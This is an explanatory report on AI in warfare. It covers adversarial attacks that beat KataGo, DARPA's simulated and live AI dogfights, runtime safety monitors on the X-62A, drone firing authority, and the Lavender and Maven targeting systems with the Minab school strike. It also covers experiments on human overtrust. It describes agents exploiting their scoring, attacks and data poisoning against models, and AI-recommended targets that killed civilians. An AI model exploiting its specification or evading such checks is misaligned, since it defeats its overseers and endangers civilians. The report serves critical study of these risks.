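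An enemy can make a weapon more likely to fail by searching for the conditions in which it does. Before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, they trained a program to trick KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacking program lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. By the 3/*n* rule, the attacking program's chance of winning a game was at most about 0.3%.

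The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The 0.3% had been a sound estimate of the old attacker's win rate, but it did not apply to an attacker that had learned something new. Phan and colleagues similarly caution that a low score on their benchmark means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

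More varied testing would still help. Testers can include fog, unfamiliar vehicles and a team paid to fool the weapon, and report the results for each condition separately. A team of this kind found the weakness in KataGo that enthusiasts and professionals had apparently missed in years of use.

### Weapons that do not learn in use

A weapons maker could object that most of this is irrelevant to them because most weapons in the field that use AI rely on narrow image recognition. Developers train the software on labelled pictures, then freeze it before installing it. It does not try to score points, invent strategies or change during a mission, so the boat and the hide-and-seek agents would be poor comparisons.

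The objection is right about those two cases. A drone that can only compare an image with a list of target types has few ways to surprise anyone. Blanchard and colleagues note that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do, so even an unpredictable weapon has a limited range of behavior.

But KataGo also did not change while Wang and colleagues were attacking it, which made their work easier because a weakness they found one day was still there the next. The problem also affects other kinds of AI. Wang and colleagues were inspired by earlier research showing that small, deliberate changes to a picture can cause gross errors in image classifiers. Blanchard and colleagues list such attacks among the hazards of autonomous weapons, along with overfitting, in which software learns its training examples too closely, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts those examples.

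Distribution shift can also affect software that does not learn in use, because the software can encounter a street, season or type of vehicle that was missing from its training images. A narrow weapon is therefore less likely to do something bizarre, but it can still attack the wrong object.

### What a game has and a war lacks

Developers can restart a game when an agent does something they did not foresee. The hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of games, and the boat could catch fire any number of times without harming anyone. An autonomous weapon's first serious mistake in combat may kill people, and the conditions that led to it may never recur closely enough for anyone to check whether a fix works.

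Games also have exact rules. KataGo's opponent could only place a stone or pass, yet KataGo still had a weakness its developers had missed. In war, an enemy can put soldiers in civilian vehicles, paint decoys or jam a radio link, and civilians can do things neither side planned for.

Finally, a game has a known score. Go players could confirm that move 37 was good because AlphaGo won under rules that everyone accepted. After the reported drone test near Bakhmut, people had to send other drones to see what the first ones had hit. Without a reliable way to score an attack, commanders may not learn whether a surprising one was a clever choice or an error, and developers have less information for correcting the software.

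Games may exaggerate the danger, because Wang and colleagues had unlimited practice against an exact copy of KataGo, while an enemy may have only a few damaged drones and an outdated version of their software. Secrecy and frequent updates would also make a weakness harder to find. But the risk grows when a military uses thousands of identical weapons, because the enemy has more chances to capture one, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

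Armed forces can recover some of the advantages of a game by training AI in simulators, as the developers of air combat agents do. A simulator offers unlimited restarts and an exact score, but its designers must decide what the score rewards and how the simulated world works. Those are the two things that went wrong in the examples of the boat and the boxes.

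## AI fighter pilots, from simulator to real aircraft

Since December 2022, AI agents that learned to fight in simulators have flown a real US fighter aircraft. The work grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run in 2019 and 2020 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. DARPA started with dogfighting because human fighter pilots have to master it before they move on to more complicated missions.

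### The contest of 2020

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and organised the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues, who worked on the contest, describes the event. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by Pope, Ide and colleagues, covers the agent that came second and describes the scoring in more detail.

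The simulated guns fired no bullets. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the agent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

**(3,000 − d) / 2,500**

An agent won when its opponent ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Agents adjusted their controls 50 times per simulated second, and at every step they received the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and health. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic.

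Heron Systems, a newcomer to defence work, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual reality headset that showed roughly the same information the agent had. The agent won all five fights, and according to Sandboxx's *AI wins flawless victory against human fighter pilot in DARPA dogfight*, Banger scored no hits.

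Janes reports that Heron's engineers looked for faults in their agent by analysing its flight patterns and holding debriefings with a subcontractor. Lockheed Martin's training is better documented. Its team used reinforcement learning to train three programs separately. One tried to get behind the opponent, and the other two took shots from any angle. A fourth program chose among them ten times a second. Each of the three programs trained for up to a month against some thirty opponents and earlier versions of the agent. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0.

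### Shooting head-on

Heron's agent won mainly through very accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first flew towards each other. US training rules forbid pilots to practise these attacks on each other because a small misjudgement can cause a collision. The agent's advantage over Banger therefore probably came partly from a tactic that real pilots rarely practise.

The scoring encouraged this tactic because it rewarded hits from any direction, and the rules that Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for a near collision. Lockheed Martin added a penalty for getting too close, but only to the program that chased opponents from behind. Its two shooting programs also learned to attack head-on.

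Heron's agent did what its makers wanted and defeated the other aircraft, unlike the boat that gamed its specification and never finished its race. The agent's scoring left out the value of its own aircraft and of anyone inside it. An air force with cheap uncrewed aircraft might accept the risk of a collision and want this behaviour.

No human could approve such a shot in time. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover 1,760 feet per second, and the opponent stays within gun range for only 1.4 seconds. The agent can adjust its aim about 70 times in that period.

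### From the simulator to the X-62A

Pope and colleagues found that their agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the same fight on another. Given identical inputs, the agent's outputs on the two processors differed by about one part in a million, and the differences built up as it took 50 actions a second. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and dealt with the problem by training the agent on numbers with fewer decimal places.

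A real aircraft differs from a simulated one in many larger ways. Its sensor readings contain errors, the air is turbulent, and no simulator reproduces its aerodynamics exactly. Lockheed Martin's team planned to train later agents with imperfect information and models of other aircraft.

DARPA's teams first loaded their AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 AI test flights that month, all against simulated opponents, with which the aircraft could not collide.

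In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to the U.S. Air Force, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

FLYING reports that the AI followed all the training rules. DefenseScoop (2024) asked who won the fights, but the Defense Department had not said when the article appeared. The public results therefore show that an agent can fight close to another aircraft without breaking the rules, but they give little evidence of how well it fights. The Air Force was confident enough to let its civilian head, Frank Kendall, ride in the aircraft in May 2024 (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic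 ride*).

### Safety limits around a learned agent

Pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights and could take over from the agent. The aircraft also has onboard safety protections that the Air Force has relied on for 30 years, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*. In April 2026 the test team tried improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

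A separate, simpler program generally enforces such a limit by checking the aircraft's movements. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft that must stay above 5,000 feet is descending at 400 feet per second and needs 1,200 feet to pull out of the dive. A program that checks 50 times a second can leave the agent in control until about 6,200 feet, then pull up. A safety pilot who needs two seconds to react has to decide by 7,000 feet, when the agent may still be about to pull up by itself. The pilot will either interrupt many harmless dives or wait too long to intervene.

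To keep the agent from hitting the ground, the checking program needs only the altitude, the rate of descent and the aircraft's performance, not a prediction of what the agent will do. It can enforce a minimum distance from other aircraft in much the same way, as long as it has their positions. But no similar calculation can establish whether an aircraft is hostile, so these limits would not stop the agent from shooting down a friendly one.

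They also depend on correct data. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft made by General Atomics, crashed in the California desert shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight. Software that calculates a safe recovery can fail in the same way if it uses the wrong weight.

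### Armed and uncrewed aircraft in 2025 and 2026

On 8 December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile (Defense-Aerospace, *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, 2025).

The US Air Force calls its own drones of this type Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In July 2026 it announced that one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", which existed only as data. The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November, as Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Both are now in production, and the Air Force wants at least 500 drones of this first generation by 2032.

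The Air Force has continued to test AI agents in crewed aircraft. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept airborne targets, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). This was a considerable step beyond the 2020 simulator, which gave the agents the enemy's location. A separate programme has begun to let agents fly modified F-16s while pilots in the cockpit monitor them, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

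The drones do not necessarily use the software from these tests, but some of the same companies are involved. Shield AI worked on the X-62A and is now competing with Anduril and Collins Aerospace to supply the drones' autonomous software.

### Who decides to fire

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In it, General Dale White says the tests show the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

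The two statements are compatible if the parameters identify one particular target. If the parameters describe any hostile aircraft within an area, the operator has approved a category of target, much as a crew does when it launches a Harpy to attack any hostile radar the weapon finds.

The July test was the more restrictive kind. According to Anduril's account in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the drone's software received a target track, an operator ordered the drone to attack it, and the drone fired. The last human decision was therefore about a specific target. But such approval is a weak safeguard unless the operator has other evidence about what the track represents, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

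The time an operator has to look for such evidence depends mostly on distance. The times below assume the two aircraft fly straight towards each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour.

| Distance between the aircraft | Time until they meet |
|---|---|
| 40 miles | 2 minutes |
| 20 miles | 1 minute |
| 5 miles | 15 seconds |
| 3,000 feet | 1.7 seconds |

The enemy may fire long before the aircraft meet, which shortens these times. A person can still reasonably approve a missile shot at long range, but in a dogfight the only realistic choice is whether to let the agent fight at all.

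### What would survive in combat

The engineers kept control of these aircraft by testing in restricted airspace, having someone ready to take over and revising the software between flights, but these safeguards are weaker in combat.

The Air Force fired both missiles at virtual targets in secluded airspace, so a mistaken identification could not have killed anyone. In war, a commander can confine a drone to an area but cannot keep friendly aircraft or airliners out of it. Attacks on the ground would bring the drones closer to civilians. *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, by Newdick (2026), suggests that the production version may carry air-to-ground weapons.

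A drone has no pilot on board to take over, so human control depends on a data link that the enemy will try to jam. If the drone may fire only on a direct order, jamming the link stops it from attacking. Commanders therefore have the same reason as in Ukraine to give it broader permission to fire before take-off.

The operator may also be busy. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a test in which an airborne F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A. In combat, the pilot would have to do this while flying the F-22 and possibly avoiding an enemy.

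Engineers can still revise the software during a war, but it takes time. After the April crash, the YFQ-42A stayed on the ground for six weeks while General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed its safety and the company updated the software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. A wartime commander may have to choose between flying the drones with a known fault and fighting without them.

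Frequent software revisions also make earlier tests less informative. The X-62A's software changed by thousands of lines between flights. Even if the software had stayed the same and all 21 flights had gone perfectly, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

### Staged testing against an enemy who adapts

The developers argue that engineers should find surprises during testing, when they can study and fix them. Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich said that the response to the YFQ-42A crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", quoted in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The crash destroyed a drone but hurt nobody, and it exposed a fault that might otherwise have appeared in combat.

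AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes the wider sequence, from digital testing to the X-62A and then to uncrewed flights for final validation. Each stage adds a few new dangers while people can still contain the others. The drones first carried dummy weapons, then practised receiving commands to fire, and only then launched a missile. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force also planned to include them in Emerald Flag, a large exercise with crewed aircraft.

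Critics can answer that an enemy will create conditions nobody tested. Enemy pilots could release flares to confuse an infrared sensor, fly aircraft the agent has never fought, or look for a manoeuvre it handles badly. Banger may have begun to find one in the fifth fight, surviving the first passes by manoeuvring sharply to draw out the fight, though the agent still won. Five fights are far too few to show what a determined opponent could find, and KataGo had a much longer winning record before researchers discovered how to beat it.

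The developers' argument for staged testing is strongest for dangers that do not adapt, such as hitting the ground or a miscalculated weight, which an enemy cannot reintroduce once engineers have corrected it. Staged testing is less convincing for air combat tactics and target identification, because an opponent can study the agent and change what it sees. The case for letting an agent fly the aircraft is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it choose whom to shoot.

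Skilled pilots paid to beat the agent could find some of its weaknesses in advance. But they would use the aircraft, sensors and jammers they have, and could only guess at those an enemy has kept secret.

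## Human approval of AI-selected targets in Gaza and Iran

The US Air Force's combat drones fire only after an operator orders them to. Decision-support systems give people a similar role across whole bombing campaigns. The software proposes targets for people to approve, and ordinary aircraft and missiles then carry out the strikes. The definition that the UN experts adopted in September 2026 does not cover such software if it cannot launch a weapon by itself.

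If an autonomous weapon mistakes a school for a barracks, it attacks the school, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake adds the school to a list of targets. The person reviewing the list can stop the attack by refusing approval, without a radio link or an abort command. But approval gives that person real control only if they have some way to discover that the entry is wrong.

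### Lavender and the 20-second check

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described how the Israeli army used such a system early in the war in Gaza. The investigation, for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. The system, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. At one point, as many as 37,000 people were potential targets because of their high scores. Fortune (2024) notes that the data behind the scores also included some civil defence workers.

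The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why it had marked someone. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He used the time to make sure the target was male. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker.

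The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. According to Abraham, the army got this figure by manually checking a random sample of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

The army also allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-level operative, and far more in a strike on a senior leader, according to the summary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Conversation describes another reported system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family.

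The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It described its software as information-management tools for analysts, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. In a reply preserved by the AI Incident Database, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. But in November 2023 it had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny Lavender's existence.

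The main disagreement is therefore about what officers did with the output. Both sides could be partly right, since an army can require independent checks that officers under pressure skip. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

Later reporting supports the claim about civilian deaths. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, many more than the army usually accepted before the war. The report does not confirm the 20-second reviews, which rest on the officers' testimony.

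### A thousand targets in a day

In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for Project Maven. It puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and users can query and summarise the material with a language model, Anthropic's Claude. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike in the same program.

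US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a newspaper report that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify the first 1,000 targets. That claim is probably too strong. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes Maven suggesting targets, giving their coordinates and ranking them by importance, but it also quotes a former senior defence official as saying that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades.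 Much of the first day's list may therefore have come from older files that the software sorted and ranked. The Pentagon has not said how many targets Maven found by itself.

People had to approve every target. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, signs off. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another human check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Software may also have a role in the legal review, since The Decoder cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for an attack.

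Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again because of the campaign's speed and scale.

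### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures.

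The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrance by early 2016. Air Force Times reported that the school had a website. Yet the building was on the US target list. One person familiar with the strike said officials had identified it as a factory.

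The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November 2026, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from anonymous officials. In March, they told the New York Times that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

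In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Staff also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

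AI reportedly played a part in the strike, but no published official finding confirms it. According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the site a Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

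In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed people instead of AI. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since analysts failed to update a record and Maven seems to have passed their error on as a recommendation. It is less clear whether the software changed the outcome. The former senior official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, so the same missiles might have hit the school without Maven.

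As far as anyone outside the Pentagon knows, the last human decision was to approve one particular building as a target. The commander who approved it has not been publicly identified. Because the building was a school and could not move, any hurry came from the campaign's schedule. Current Tomahawk cruise missiles can accept new instructions in flight, but nobody who believed the record had a reason to send any. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires.

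### Minutes per target

The average time available for reviewing a target follows from a simple division:

**minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each reviewer works) / (targets × checks per target)**

The cases below are illustrative because the staffing of the Iran campaign is not public. They assume that every reviewer spends an entire 12-hour shift reviewing. The staff sizes come from a comparison that CSIS quotes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The pace of 400 targets a day is the middle of the range that Al-Monitor gives for the campaign after its first three weeks.

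| Illustrative case | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day, 20 reviewers | 14.4 |
| The same, with two people checking each target | 7.2 |
| 400 targets a day, 20 reviewers | 36 |
| 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 reviewers | 1,440 |

These figures are too low for the first day of a war, because staff can spend months preparing that day's target list. They are more realistic later, when new targets arrive daily. Cutting the staff from 2,000 people to 20 may barely slow the work if the other 1,980 were mostly collecting data that software can now collect, but some of them might also have recognised a mistake.

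The number of wrong targets left after review depends on how many were on the list and what share of them reviewers catch. This second illustration assumes they catch half.

| Share of the list that is wrong | Wrong targets in 1,000 | Left after review | Left in 13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 650 |

Reviewers may catch fewer than half of the errors, and laboratory experiments on overtrust have tested how well people detect them. More time helps only if reviewers use it to check new information. A reviewer who spends all 1,440 minutes rereading a file that lists the school as a "naval base" will still approve it as a target, but a two-minute internet search might prevent that.

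### What commanders settle before anyone approves a strike

An officer reviewing names from Lavender worked within limits set by others, including the score at which a person became a target. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people score above 90, of whom 9,500 are militants, and another 20,000 score between 80 and 90, of whom 12,000 are militants. With the threshold at 90, 5% of the people on the list are civilians. If a commander wants more targets and lowers the threshold to 80, the list triples and the civilian share rises to 28%. An accuracy check done at the old threshold no longer applies, but the officer still sees one name at a time and has the same 20 seconds for each.

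Whoever sets the limits on civilian deaths also decides a great deal in advance. If the limit is 15 per strike, officers can approve 100 strikes that they expect to kill 1,500 civilians in total without breaking it. Attacking people at home makes a strike more likely to come close to the limit, because their families are there.

In Iran, the pace of the campaign mattered more. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to review them. Even without a formal quota, if commanders expect several hundred strikes a day, staff have to find that many targets. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Keeping up the pace at that point means striking old sites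 again or accepting weaker candidates.

Political leaders also influenced the outcome. According to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised "no stupid rules of engagement". A letter from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) cites reports that Central Command's staff for preventing civilian harm fell from more than ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said no such specialists assessed the school before the strike.

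If CNN's account is right, senior commanders had control of targeting at Minab, though the reviewers below them may have had little. According to CNN, the commanders knew that some of their intelligence was old, had the authority to wait for a new check, and chose to go ahead.

### The case for using more AI

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such technology, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could leave people more time to think, and it can search far more material than they can. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error at Minab, because a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts propose automatically checking every target against public maps. Lawfare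 blames the Defense Department's process for selecting targets, whether or not it includes AI.

This defence is convincing about what software could do, but less so about how the US military used Maven, which already had an enormous amount of data and reportedly recommended the school as a target anyway. The military's targeting platform had warned that its intelligence was old, and a better warning would not have helped if commanders had bypassed that one too. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries do not get features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

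CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The figures it cites cover speed, staff and the number of targets, but not how often the targets were correct.

To test this directly, testers would give two groups of analysts the same sites, including schools and clinics whose real use the testers know, and let only one group use the software. They would then count the civilian sites each group approved and the military sites it rejected. For real campaigns, the armed forces would need to record the source of each target, the age of the evidence, the time people spent reviewing the target, and how often they rejected targets. They would also have to find out what each strike hit. If reviewers reject one target in 1,000 and later checks show that one in 100 was wrong, the reviewers are missing most of the errors.

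Investigators would have to check about 2,300 targets in each group for such a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. The Iran campaign alone provides more than enough strikes for one group, but earlier wars are an imperfect comparison because the targets and the fighting were different.

The US military has not published this kind of data, and its follow-up at Minab was incomplete. Analysts normally assess the damage from a noteworthy strike in three stages. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered the third and most thorough stage for the school by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

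Other possible errors are in dispute. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, Cooper then said that US munitions had no connection to any of these sites except the school in Minab. If Cooper is right, the error rate for such sites may be low, but nobody outside the military can check the statement without the assessments behind it.

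## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's wrong target

Outsiders rarely learn which targets in a bombing campaign were wrong, so they cannot work out how many errors the reviewers caught. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer in every case, so they can give people bad advice on purpose and count how often people follow it.

Psychologists call taking a machine's bad advice an error of commission, which is one form of automation bias. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado made this error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

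### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 undergraduates and 423 online volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence and heard a robot's opinion. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

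The robot could not process images, and it disagreed with half of the answers whether or not they were right. It had warned participants that it could make mistakes. The researchers had also shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

| | Undergraduates | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
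| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online volunteers' final answers were less accurate than random guesses and much less accurate than their first answers. The robot's appearance made little difference. A machine that gave its opinion only in a text box, which is closer to real targeting software, changed 65.1% of answers, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid.

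Changing one's mind was not necessarily foolish. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, a machine is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the machine is right is:

**q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]**

For a person who is right 72% of the time, this gives 28% if the machine guesses at random and 78% if it is right 90% of the time. Switching is therefore the better choice whenever the machine is more accurate than the person. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so by their own estimates they were right to switch. Their mistake was rating an untested machine so highly, and they could not correct it during the task because nobody told them which answers were right.

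People who were less confident deferred to the machine more often. Undergraduates who reversed their answers had an average initial confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. The undergraduates were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which is a small protection against wrongful attacks.

### Cadets and the general public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task where people could sometimes check the answer for themselves. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their own answer, and did so 23% of the time.

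People with a moderate AI background were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their predicted rate of switching was 25%, compared with 20% among people with the least background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. However, the two researchers counted every switch, including sensible ones, so the lower rate among the most experienced people does not prove that this group caught more errors.

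Harder rounds raised switching by three to four percentage points. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice at a predicted rate of 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the public.

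Both rates probably understate how often people gave way to the machine. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. If first answers were about as accurate as practice answers, cadets who started out right switched to the machine's wrong answer roughly 11% of the time, and members of the public roughly 35%.

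Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart.

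Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). The matched public hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it did not help the cadets. At a real headquarters, the usefulness of such a label would depend on the quality of the testing.

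### Acting to fire and acting to stop

Engineers often describe automation on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 5, a person is in the loop, and at level 6, a person is on the loop with a limited time to veto. Sharkey (2018) adapted research of this kind into a set of levels for weapons and offered it to the states in the CCW in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

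Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared different levels of automation in a simulated attack on air defences. Cummings and Mitchell describe the experiment in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The 12 participants, who included students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel, each supervised four drones. Nine had to arm and fire the weapons themselves, with varying amounts of help from the computer. For the other three, the computer armed and fired unless they vetoed the action, which they had up to 30 seconds to do. Occasionally a chat message removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message could destroy the wrong target.

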